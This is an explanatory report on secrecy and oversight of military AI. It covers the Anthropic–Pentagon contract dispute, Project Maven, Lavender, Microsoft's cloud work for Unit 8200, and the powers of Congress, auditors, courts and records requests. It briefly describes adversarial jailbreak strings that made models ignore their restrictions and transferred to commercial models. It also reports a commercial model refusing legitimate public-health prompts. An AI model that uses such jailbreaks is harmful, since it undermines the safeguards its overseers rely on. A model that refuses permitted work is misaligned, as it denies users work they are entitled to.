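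Her case is weaker where the research itself creates the danger. A company that uses a month of computing power to turn a theoretical weakness into a working attack has created something worth stealing, and defenders may gain little from it if they already know they must replace the code. The government could reasonably ask for limits on developing working attacks without restricting the search for weaknesses.

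### Who gets to know

Defenders usually want to know which system has the flaw and how bad it is. Here they can do a lot without those details, because the advice for nearly everyone is to move to the new standards. But an organisation with thousands of machines has to decide where to start. Johnson points out that neither the government nor the companies have identified the affected codes or said whether the findings break them or only weaken the assumptions behind them.

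In the absence of information, rumours spread, including claims that banks were days or weeks from disaster. According to The Rupture Brief, bitcoin briefly rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 on 5 December in response to a statement that left open whether the findings affected bitcoin at all. Some companies knew more than others. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that "we were briefed on something" and that he could not yet give all the details.

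The NSA helps decide who gets such briefings, and it also breaks codes. In the 1970s both roles shaped its work on the Data Encryption Standard, which IBM had designed for banks and government offices. The agency helped make sure that the code resisted the secret attack IBM had found. According to the NSA's own declassified history, it also pressed IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two settled on 56.

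Each bit added to a key's length doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that could test about 90 billion keys a second.

| Key length | Longest search on the 1998 machine |
|---|---|
| 48 bits, which the NSA wanted | 52 minutes |
| 56 bits, the compromise | 9 days |
| 64 bits, IBM's original design | 6½ years |

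In 2026, by contrast, the agency is publicly urging everyone to adopt stronger codes quickly, which counts against the suspicion that it mainly wants to keep the weaknesses for itself. It still has a reason to prefer that foreign governments learn the details late, because the longer they take to switch, the more of their messages it may be able to read.

The NSA also sometimes fails to keep such things secret. For about five years it kept quiet about a flaw in Microsoft Windows that it used for spying. It warned Microsoft only after losing control of its tool for exploiting the flaw, which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published in April 2017. A month later North Korean hackers used the flaw to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world, including many in British hospitals.

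## Contracts, leaks and lawsuits: how military AI work is concealed

Armed forces often build on AI models that the public can also use. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and anyone can pay to use a version of it. The secrets in such projects are mostly what the military adds to the model and how it uses the result. Outsiders have learned about this from employees and soldiers who talked to journalists and, in 2026, from lawsuits in which Anthropic and the Pentagon argued over who could see what.

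### What is secret when the model is on sale

Suppose a navy licenses a commercial model to help find submarines and retrains it on recordings from its underwater microphones. It connects the model to live sensors and to the software that sends out aircraft, decides who must approve an attack, tests the system and takes it to sea. The navy might name the model in a press release, but it would guard the recordings, because a foreign navy could learn from them which of its submarines the microphones had picked up, and where.

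| Part of the project | Is it public? | Who normally knows the details |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Yes, if it is on sale | The developer, though anyone can test the public version |
| Added training data | No | The agency that collected it and the cleared contractors who prepare it |
| Links to weapons or intelligence systems | Rarely | The military office in charge and its main contractor |
| Rules of use | In part | The developer knows its contract; commanders know their orders |
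| Test results | Rarely | Military testers and cloud companies; the developer gets some feedback |
| Operations | Rarely | The unit, its commanders and sometimes the main contractor |
| Failures | Mostly after a leak or an inquiry | The unit and its investigators; the developer, if someone tells it |

Even the base model may differ from the one on sale. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic makes for national security customers, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms for military users allow some work that the ordinary terms forbid, including offensive cyber operations. The difference can affect an agency's work. In 2025 the commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners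 fixed the problem.

### The military's reasons

Secrecy protects intelligence sources. If a model flags a warehouse because someone inside it phoned an arms dealer, publishing the reason would reveal to the dealer that the call was monitored. During the Second World War, the British sent reconnaissance aircraft over convoys they already knew about from decoded messages, so that the enemy would think the aircraft had found them. An AI system that combines phone records, satellite images and informants' reports makes sources harder to protect, because one accurate explanation of its answer could expose all of them.

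Secrecy also stops an enemy from adapting. Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, published a book under his initials in 2021 about using AI to find targets. He listed changing phones every few months among the clues that might mark someone as a militant. A militant who read this could keep the same phone.

Commercial models make the problem worse, since an enemy who knows which one an army uses can buy access and practise attacking it. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to find strings of odd text that made the models ignore their restrictions. The same strings often worked on some closed commercial models but hardly ever on another. An attack developed on a model's public version would probably have a better chance against its military version.

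Test results can be as useful to an enemy as the system itself. Suppose that software spots 90 per cent of tanks on clear days and 50 per cent in fog, and that one day in five is foggy. If the enemy moves its tanks on any day, the software spots

0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82 per cent

of them. An enemy who had read the test report would move only in fog, and the software would spot 50 per cent.

These are good reasons to hide the training data, the connections and the detailed test results. They are much weaker reasons to hide the limits in the supplier's contract or, apart from the risk of practice attacks, the supplier's name. Publishing a clause against mass surveillance of Americans, for example, would not help an enemy find a submarine. Failures are the hardest case, because an enemy could learn from a report when the system goes wrong, but so could the engineers who could repair it and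 the legislators who pay for it.

### Contracts, networks and clearances

A classified contract comes with instructions on which facts are classified and at what level. The public may learn that the contract exists and what it costs, but not what the work is. A subcontract can hide the supplier's identity, because public notices often name only the main contractor.

The Pentagon assigns each cloud service an Impact Level based on the most sensitive data it may hold. In June 2025, Claude received approval for Levels 4 and 5, which cover sensitive but unclassified information. Level 6 covers secret data, and Level 7, which Breaking Defense (2026) calls a semi-official term, goes beyond that. Classified networks are separate from the public internet, so a developer cannot monitor how its model is used there as it does with ordinary customers.

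A company also needs a clearance for its premises and management before it can do classified work. Anthropic's Top Secret clearance took 18 months. Employees on the project need their own clearances, and their non-disclosure agreements apply inside the company too. A cleared engineer who finds that a model mistakes ambulances for army trucks may not be allowed to tell the colleagues training the next version.

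### Special access programmes

The Pentagon can set up a special access programme for its most sensitive work. Someone already in the programme must nominate each newcomer, who needs a clearance, must sign another non-disclosure agreement and may face a random polygraph test, according to the Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024). Officials may admit that an acknowledged programme exists, but they may not confirm the existence of an unacknowledged one to anyone without access. A waived programme is an unacknowledged one that the defence secretary has exempted from normal reporting to Congress.

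| Programme | What officials may say in public | Who in Congress can have access |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged | That it exists, but not the secret details | Members of the defence committees, and of the intelligence committees if it concerns intelligence |
| Unacknowledged | Nothing | The same members, in secret |
| Waived | Nothing | Each committee's chair and senior minority member, their staff directors and one security manager |

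The U.S. Code's *Title 10* requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of any special access programme 30 days before starting it. It also required annual reports on each programme's cost and progress until December 2021, according to a note in the Code. The secretary's waiver power, as worded, covers what goes into reports but not the 30-day notice.

The companies involved cannot fill the gaps on their own. Under the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024), a contractor needs approval from the Pentagon office that manages special access programmes before giving material about one to a member of Congress. Inside Defense also reported Pentagon guidance that keeps the programmes' documents classified for 40 years unless officials extend the period. If that rule still applies, a document from 2026 will become public at the end of 2066.

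Such secrecy can also hide mistakes from people who could correct them. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) cites the navy's A-12 aircraft, a multi-billion-dollar failure, as one reason critics thought special access fostered mismanagement. In 1991 the House Armed Services Committee concluded that the system was "adversely affecting the national security it is intended to support". Management has since become more standardised, but the federation says outsiders cannot tell whether the programmes succeed more often. Outsiders also cannot tell how many of the programmes involve AI. A failed AI project might cost far less than an aircraft and would be easier to overlook.

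### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon never hid the existence of Project Maven. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, set it up in April 2017 because the military was collecting far more drone video than its analysts could watch. People labelled vehicles, buildings and other objects in many images, and software learned from these to find the same kinds of objects in new footage.

Neither the Pentagon nor Google announced that Google was working on a Pentagon AI project. Gizmodo revealed it in March 2018, after Google employees had discussed the project on an internal mailing list. The Intercept reported that the work ran through another contractor, ECS Federal, so a search of public contract records for Google's name would have missed it. In leaked emails about how to present the deal, later reported by the New York Times, Fei-Fei Li, a senior scientist at Google's cloud business,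 advised colleagues to "avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI".

Google had told employees that the contract was worth about $9 million, but internal emails mentioned $15 million and hopes of reaching $250 million a year. About 4,000 employees signed a letter against the project and around a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract.

Google described its software as a way to flag images for people to review, for "non-offensive uses". That description may have been accurate, but analysts look at drone video partly to choose targets, and Google could not control what they did with a flagged image. The Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers. In February 2024, almost six years after Google's employees had objected, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of the US command for the Middle East, confirmed to Bloomberg that Maven's software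 had helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes that month.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. The terms barred the military from using Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for "lethal autonomous warfare", in which the AI would attack people without human control. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

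Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also said existing law did not anticipate how much AI could find out about Americans from large collections of data. The Pentagon held that the law and the government, rather than a supplier, should decide how the armed forces fight. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to label the company a risk to military supply chains, or to force it to supply Claude on the grounds that it was essential to national security.

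Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could no longer do any business with the company. The formal decision followed on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official handling the negotiations, wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here".

Military secrecy made the dispute worse, and two incidents help explain why. On 3 January American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive then questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts press reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with the contractor, Palantir, about Claude's role in the Maduro operation. Michael said this made him doubt whether Anthropic would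 keep its software running. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object. Judge Rita Lin of the California court found nothing in the government's record about what had worried the executive. The details of Claude's part in the operation remain secret.

Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders proposed that the Pentagon phone the company for permission whenever it needed an exception to the two limits. If they did, the military's objection is a good one, because an officer would have to tell a private company about a secret operation just before it began and then wait for an answer. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

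The lawsuits produced an unusually clear account of what a developer can see on a military network. Anthropic delivers a model to the Pentagon or its contractor and then cannot change it, switch it off or read the prompts. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. Pentagon testers and cloud companies evaluate each new model without the developer's supervision. The two limits on use were therefore only contractual promises. Most of this account came from Anthropic, which had an interest in appearing unable to interfere, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had offered no evidence to contradict it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

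The courts disagreed about what followed. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that the government had made two designations under different laws. On 27 August Lin set aside the first, ruling that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. She noted that the Pentagon's only written justification was a four-page memo.

The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority held that the broader law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic could not alter a model already in use, but it shaped Claude's behaviour each time it trained a new version, and the Pentagon would eventually need new versions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targeted deception and sabotage and did not cover honest, open limits on use.

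The majority's concern about future versions is valid, since testers might miss refusals that a developer had trained into a model, but it applies to every supplier's models and so is a weak reason for singling out Anthropic. The company asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

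### Eight suppliers and few details

The Pentagon soon found other suppliers. On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements to put AI from seven companies on classified networks at Levels 6 and 7. Washington Technology's *Pentagon makes agreements with 7 companies to add AI to classified networks* (2026) lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Oracle joined later that day. In 2025 Google had dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, and it was now back in openly announced military AI work.

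This time the suppliers' names were public from the start, but officials did not disclose what the contracts were worth, when the companies would deliver or which models would go first, according to WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026). A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies had not yet finished negotiating. The announcement, as quoted by DW, said the military would put the products to "lawful operational use", which sounds close to what Anthropic had refused.

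It is hard to tell whether the other companies accepted fewer limits than Anthropic wanted. OpenAI, which had announced its own deal for classified networks in late February, said its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. It planned to run its own safety software and keep cleared engineers involved. Amodei, a competitor who had just lost the Pentagon's business, dismissed those arrangements as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. Outsiders cannot settle the argument without the full contracts and evidence of how the safety software performs.

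### Lavender

The most detailed account of AI in targeting comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed them for an April 2024 report in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, on a system called Lavender. They said that Lavender scored Gaza's residents on how likely they were to be militants, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects.

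According to Abraham's sources, the army checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 90 per cent were right. It then let officers rely on the list. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. If the sample was representative, a tenth of 37,000 names would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked. At 20 seconds each, one officer could get through the whole list in

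37,000 × 20 seconds = 740,000 seconds ≈ 206 hours

or about five working weeks. Marking someone did not always lead to a strike, so these figures do not give the number of people killed by mistake.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It called the system "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It said that the database was not a list of people approved for attack and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

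Both accounts describe software that combines intelligence about individuals. They differ on whether it scored people and on how carefully officers checked the results, and the second difference matters more to someone on the list. The sources were anonymous, but there were six of them, and some of what they described fits Sariel's book. A Unit 8200 officer had also told a conference at Tel Aviv University in 2023 that the unit used machine learning to find new suspects who resembled known ones. The claim that some such tool exists is therefore well supported, but the claim that checks took 20 seconds rests only on the interviews. The army has not released its error tests or the rules that officers followed.

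Unit 8200 reportedly built Lavender itself. Without an outside developer there were no protesting employees, as at Google, and no supplier who could sue.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

The same unit did rely on an American company, Microsoft, to store its data. In May 2025, after its employees protested, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its cloud or AI services to harm people in Gaza. It added that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own machines.

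On 6 August the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was keeping recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. They based the report on leaked company documents and interviews with people at Microsoft and in Israeli intelligence. A Dutch data centre held about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equal to roughly 200 million hours of audio. Some of the intelligence sources said officers had used the recordings to prepare air strikes. The Israeli army replied that Microsoft did not store or process data for it.

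Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the review had found support for parts of the report, including the military's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. The finding contradicted the army's denial. Microsoft cut off the unit's access to some services, though the Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the recordings elsewhere in August.

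To respect the customer's privacy, Microsoft had the investigators examine its own bills, documents and messages rather than listen to the calls. They could establish how much storage the military was buying, but not whose calls were in the files or whether a recording had led to a strike.

### What a supplier can check

Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, but the company learned of a possible breach from journalists. Anthropic had even less information, since it could see neither the prompts nor the risk scores. Google's engineers understood more about Maven because they worked on the software, but they too did not know what happened after an analyst opened an image.

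Even a developer that could read every prompt might not recognise a breach of its contract. Suppose the contract bars mass surveillance of Americans, and an agency asks a model to summarise a phone call. The request looks much the same whether the caller is a foreign general or a teacher in Ohio. To recognise a breach, the developer would have to know who the callers were and how many other people the agency was listening to, and these are among the facts an intelligence agency guards most closely.

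A developer can instead train the model to refuse certain tasks. The model keeps this training on a classified network, though it may miss a forbidden task that someone has split into harmless-looking steps. Under the Washington court's ruling, such training could help the Pentagon label the developer a supply-chain risk. A developer that relies on contract terms avoids that problem but cannot tell whether the military is keeping to them.

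Cleared employees could watch the system from inside, as OpenAI proposed, but they would still need permission to tell their managers what they saw. Alternatively, a cleared inspector, independent of both sides, could read the logs and tell the developer only whether the military had kept to the terms. Claude Gov's risk scores could help the inspector decide where to look. The Pentagon would have to give another person access to its secrets, which is a real drawback, but a smaller one than letting the company read the prompts.

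A supplier may also have signed away its right to act on what it learns. In October 2025 the Guardian reported on leaked Israeli finance ministry documents about a 2021 cloud contract with Google and Amazon. According to the documents, the companies may not suspend the government's access even if its use breaks their terms of service. They also agreed to alert Israel secretly if a foreign court ordered them to hand over Israeli data and barred them from telling anyone. The signal would be a small payment to Israel based on the foreign country's dialling code, so an Italian order (+39) would prompt a payment of 3,900 shekels. Both companies denied evading their legal obligations.

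## Audits, hearings and records requests: what overseers can see

A company that sells a model to an army usually cannot check what the army does with it. Congress, government auditors, inspectors general and judges have more power to ask about it, and some are allowed to read classified files. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former lawyer at the National Security Council, argued in her 2025 book *The Double Black Box* that AI will make their work much harder.

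### Deeks's argument

Deeks describes official secrecy as an outer box that hides national security decisions from the public and most of the government, and the AI model as an inner box. What the model has learned is spread across billions of numbers, so even the people who built it usually cannot say why it gave a particular answer.

Government secrecy and the opacity of AI each make the other harder to overcome. In *The Double Black Box*, her own summary in Just Security, Deeks explains that overseers need to find out whether a secret programme is lawful and effective, who is accountable for its mistakes and how officials justify it. Suppose a strike hits the wrong house. If an analyst picked the house, a cleared investigator can ask which reports the analyst relied on. If software put it at the top of a list, the analyst may know only its ranking. The programmers cannot explain the ranking,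 a contractor chose the training data, and secrecy keeps out the academics and journalists who often find faults in commercial models.

*Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025) recounts Deeks's warning that Congress may not know whether analysts used AI to write an important intelligence report, or how far a weapon was acting by itself when it killed civilians. Congress therefore may not know which incidents to investigate. The war with Iran later provided an example. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the US command for the Middle East had used Claude in its bombing campaign, partly to identify targets. A strike on the first day had killed 120 schoolchildren. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that when Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the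 company's tools had played a part in the strike, he said he did not know.

Deeks's main case study is cyber operations. An autonomous American program defending a network could clash with an autonomous foreign program attacking it, and the exchange could grow into an armed conflict that nobody decided to start. Congress, which has the constitutional power to declare war, would learn of it afterwards.

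She wants Congress to pass a law on high-risk uses of AI, modelled on the one for covert action. The president would have to approve each use personally, after advice from the agencies and their lawyers, and then notify Congress. The law would also ban AI from nuclear command and control. A new joint committee on AI would have permanent expert staff, and an independent board with clearances would review programmes from inside the executive branch.

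### What her critics say

Faiza Patel, who works on national security at the Brennan Center, agrees with most of this but doubts that the covert action model fits. A president approves a covert action once, for a particular purpose, whereas a system that helps commanders follow a battle may run continuously. If it makes 10,000 recommendations a day and 1 per cent are wrong, a rule requiring a report on each mistake would overwhelm the committee with 100 reports a day. Congress would have to decide in advance which kinds of decision and incident it wanted to hear about. Patel also asks whether legislators and their staff would understand the training data or test results if they got them.

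In the podcast *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, said that hearings and presidential signatures may get past government secrecy but don't reveal how an AI system reaches its outputs. Deeks conceded that they probably could not do so directly. She hoped that officials who expected to face questions would insist on systems that give reasons, though she warned that a model can make up a plausible reason. Congress could also cut off funding until a system became more accurate.

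That second answer is better than it may sound, because an overseer can measure a model's mistakes without understanding their cause. Suppose that an agency tells Congress its software is right 95 per cent of the time, and an inspector checks 400 of its past answers. If the agency is right, the inspector should find about

400 × 0.05 = 20 mistakes

and, allowing for chance, rarely more than 29. An inspector who finds 40 knows that the agency's figure is wrong. But someone has to let the inspector see the 400 answers, and someone has to know the truth about each. After an air strike, often nobody does.

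Other critics ask whether AI is so different. According to Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks’s New Book, The Double Black Box*, Martin Lederman of Georgetown University questioned at a September 2025 panel on the book whether accurate AI differs in kind from the secret techniques that intelligence agencies already use. Rozenshtein has made the related argument that a government lawyer can never be sure what a human officer is thinking, whereas engineers could train a model on the laws of war and keep improving it.

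Deeks replied by citing an experiment by Lisa Shay, who taught at West Point, and her colleagues. They asked 52 programmers, in three groups, to write software to enforce a speed limit. One group was to follow the letter of the law, another its intent, and the third a detailed specification. The programs issued very different numbers of tickets on the same driving data, because the programmers had to decide questions such as whether three seconds of speeding counts. The laws of war are far vaguer than a speed limit. The experiment is a good reason not to trust a claim that software "complies with the law". It is also a reason to let overseers read the software, because the code contains choices that a police officer would make without writing them down.

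Deeks assumes in her book that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at nearly every task, is not imminent. Rozenshtein and Asaf Lubin of Indiana University think it may be. Deeks answers that its arrival would make the problem worse and her remedies more necessary. That seems right, but its arrival would also strengthen Patel's doubts about whether legislators could keep up.

The most damaging objections concern whether officials and companies will resist, rather than the technology. Lederman said that intelligence officials now have to give the president the answers he wants or lose their jobs, which would silence the government lawyers Deeks relies on. Deeks had hoped that technology companies would push back, but she told the panel that she had grown more pessimistic as they lost interest in ethics. Anthropic did push back five months later, and the dispute made some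 contract terms public, but the Pentagon signed up other suppliers within months.

She also places some hope in allies, who can see parts of American programmes that the American public cannot, and who may refuse to take part for legal reasons. A Dutch or British general who objects in a classified meeting could well change a programme, though voters in either country would probably never hear of it.

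### What American overseers can reach

| Overseer | Can reach | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Defence and intelligence committees | Budgets, classified briefings, witnesses | Members must know what to ask, and only a few may see the most secret programmes |
| Inspectors general | Their department's files and staff | The defence secretary can stop an inquiry that touches intelligence or sensitive operations |
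| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Pentagon records, including classified ones | Much weaker access to intelligence agencies |
| Courts | Whatever a lawsuit turns on | The state secrets privilege |
| Records requests | Mostly unclassified papers | Exemptions for secrets, business information and drafts |
| Public inventories | AI used by civilian agencies | They leave out military and intelligence uses |
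| Whistleblowers | Whatever the insider has seen | They may tell only cleared people, and have weak protection against reprisals |

### Congress and its auditors

Committees can demand almost any information, but the officials they ask may not have it. The Pentagon's research office estimated that it knew about only 70 to 80 per cent of what the army, navy and air force were developing in AI and a few other advanced fields, according to The Washington Times (2026), reporting on a GAO study. Each of these fields received more than $1 billion in 2025. A senator who asked that office for a complete list of military AI projects would not get one, even if everyone cooperated.

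Congress learns more when it sends in auditors. In 2024 the Senate Armed Services Committee asked GAO to examine how the Pentagon oversees "Responsible AI", its name for making AI safe and trustworthy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, is probably the most informative public audit of American military AI so far. It found that the department had reported 378 uses of AI by February, and that the office in charge of them had moved down the hierarchy. The office answered to the deputy defence secretary until August 2025, and has since answered to the under secretary for research, Emil Michael, who also led the negotiations with Anthropic.

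The Pentagon council that coordinates Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that officials blamed other priorities, and that during the gap four parts of the department ran into problems the council might have helped them solve. In February 2026 the office had filled three of its ten authorized posts for this work.

GAO also surveyed officials from ten projects, among them systems that recognise targets automatically. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's six principles for responsible AI, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least first steps.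 The sample is also so small that, even if GAO had drawn it at random, four out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 12 and 74 per cent.

The audit is more reliable on the office than on the weapons. Auditors can see without secret files that a council has stopped meeting or that seven posts are vacant, but the public report does not establish whether the target recognition works. The meaning of "responsible" has also changed. A strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026 adds that responsible AI means using models free of suppliers' restrictions on lawful military uses, so a project could now meet that definition by dropping the limits Anthropic wanted.

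The Pentagon accepted GAO's two recommendations, to define the council's role and to deal with the staff shortage. GAO cannot force the Pentagon to carry them out, and a GAO representative told NPR that the Pentagon had done neither by 22 October.

### Inspectors general

An inspector general works inside the department and can go through its files without a lawsuit. In December 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general published a report on Hegseth's use of Signal, a commercial messaging app, to share details of air strikes in Yemen shortly before they began. The report concluded that he had broken department policy and created a risk to the operation. The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee had requested the inquiry. Hegseth declined to be interviewed and sent a written statement.

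The case shows that an inspector can investigate a sitting defence secretary over a secret operation and publish much of the result, though it did not involve AI. It helped that a journalist had been in the chat group by mistake and had already published the messages, because there is no such witness when an AI system picks the wrong target.

The post is also easy to weaken. In January 2025 Donald Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. In September a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were illegal but did not reinstate the inspectors. In January Trump also removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which Deeks suggests as a model for an AI oversight body. The removals left the board without enough members to open new investigations.

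### Courts

Two old cases give the government its strongest defences. In *Totten* (1876), the estate of a Union spy sued for his unpaid wages, and the Supreme Court held that nobody may sue over a secret espionage contract. In *Reynolds* (1953), the Court let the air force withhold the accident report on a bomber crash from the widows of three civilians on board. The Congressional Research Service's *The State Secrets Privilege* explains that the *Totten* rule ends a case at once, while the *Reynolds* rule excludes particular evidence and may let the case continue without it. The accident report became public about half a century later, and it described poor maintenance and contained little about the secret equipment on board.

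Both rules would apply to a person who sued over a secret AI system. Someone an algorithm had wrongly marked as a terrorist, for example, would first need to learn of the marking and then need evidence about a system the government may refuse to discuss.

Anthropic got much further in court in 2026 because its case did not depend on such evidence. The company already knew the terms of its contract, and the judges could decide whether the Pentagon had punished it unlawfully without finding out how Claude had been used in Venezuela. The lawsuits revealed a good deal about how a supplier's model reaches a classified network, but almost nothing about how the model is used there.

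The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and approves certain surveillance, can see inside intelligence agencies' work. Deeks expects it to ask about training data and error rates when an agency relies on AI to justify watching someone. Patel is less sure it would ask, and wants Congress to require the answers. She would also extend the court's questions to surveillance under Section 702, which needs no individual orders and covered nearly 300,000 foreign targets in 2024.

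### Records requests

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask an agency for its records and sue if it refuses. In 2026 The Intercept, an American news site, used it to obtain more than 400 pages on the Pentagon's contracts with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Officials had blacked out many passages. The papers show that the companies agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy and to forecast the risks of their own products. An OpenAI amendment for classified networks, dated 27 February, allows the company's engineers to work with combat commands. Officials blacked out all of the amendment's "System Oversight" section.

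The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a clause that called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning that they would seldom turn down a military request. The journalists had asked only for final contracts, and the government's lawyer confirmed that the document containing the clause was one. Hours later, after the journalists had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard the confirmation. OpenAI said that the page came from an earlier draft and that it had rejected the wording. The Pentagon said the phrase appears in none of its active contracts with the company.

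OpenAI may well be right, since agencies do sometimes release the wrong documents. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright.) The Pentagon could settle the matter by releasing the final page, which its lawyer has promised to do without giving a date. The later contract covers classified networks, where the terms matter most, but the text under the same heading is blacked out, so readers cannot check what the two sides agreed.

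Other requesters got less. The Air Force Research Laboratory responded to a request about a generative AI contract with many fully blacked-out pages, according to 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages of Redactions*. In September 2026 Democracy Defenders Fund, a legal group, sued on behalf of The War Horse, a military news site, after the Pentagon refused to disclose how its senior officials use generative AI (*DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership's Records*, 2026).

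On 7 August 2026, the advocacy group Protect Democracy requested the White House's unpublished framework for reviewing frontier models, and on 1 September it sued four agencies. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) asks only for unclassified material, such as the terms, the participants and the criteria for choosing trusted partners. Since officials have said that the framework is not classified, they cannot easily use the exemption for classified records, but they can still argue that the papers contain internal advice or companies' confidential information. The group argues that new models appear every few weeks, so records that arrive in a year would describe rules that no longer matter.

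### Inventories and whistleblowers

Civilian agencies must publish lists of their AI uses. An earlier GAO review counted about 1,200 current and planned uses at 20 agencies. A citizen can learn from the lists that, for example, a border agency analyses camera footage with AI, and then ask more about it. The Pentagon does not have to list its uses individually, so its 378 uses are reported only as a total.

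A presidential memorandum of October 2024 directed the national security agencies to keep annual inventories of AI that could seriously affect people's rights or safety, but did not require them to publish these. Patel proposes unclassified summaries. A line such as "software that ranks people for further surveillance, in use since 2025, error rate tested" would reveal very little to an enemy but would let a committee member know what to ask for.

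A worker in an intelligence agency who sees a serious abuse can report it to an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether the complaint is credible. If it is, the agency's head has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees. The process can take much longer. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, had been waiting since the previous May. Her office replied that the deadline did not apply because the inspector general had not found the complaint credible. Outsiders can hardly judge that because the complaint was classified.

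Company employees have an even less certain route. An OpenAI manager resigned in March 2026 in protest at the company's Pentagon deal, but disclosed nothing secret. A bill introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley in 2025 would protect people who report dangers at AI companies. It would help an engineer who was punished for telling Congress about an unsafe commercial model, but it would not authorise anyone to discuss a classified one. The leaks about Google, Microsoft and Lavender became public because people went to journalists, at some risk to themselves.

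### Europe's exemptions

Deeks's proposals assume that Congress could legislate on military AI. The European Union's AI Act is far more detailed than any American AI law, but it exempts systems used "exclusively" for military or national security purposes, whether by armies or private contractors. The EU's founding treaty leaves national security to each member state, so the Union had little power to regulate these systems.

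The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If an army lends its image recognition software to the border police, the police have to follow the Act. A company that sells a general model to the public keeps its duties for that model even if an army also buys it, but the version that the army retrains and connects to a weapon is outside the Act.

The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU and runs the European Court of Human Rights, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention does not cover national defence, and countries need not apply it to AI that protects their national security, provided they respect international law and their own democratic institutions. That condition is vague, and each government is the first to judge whether it has complied.

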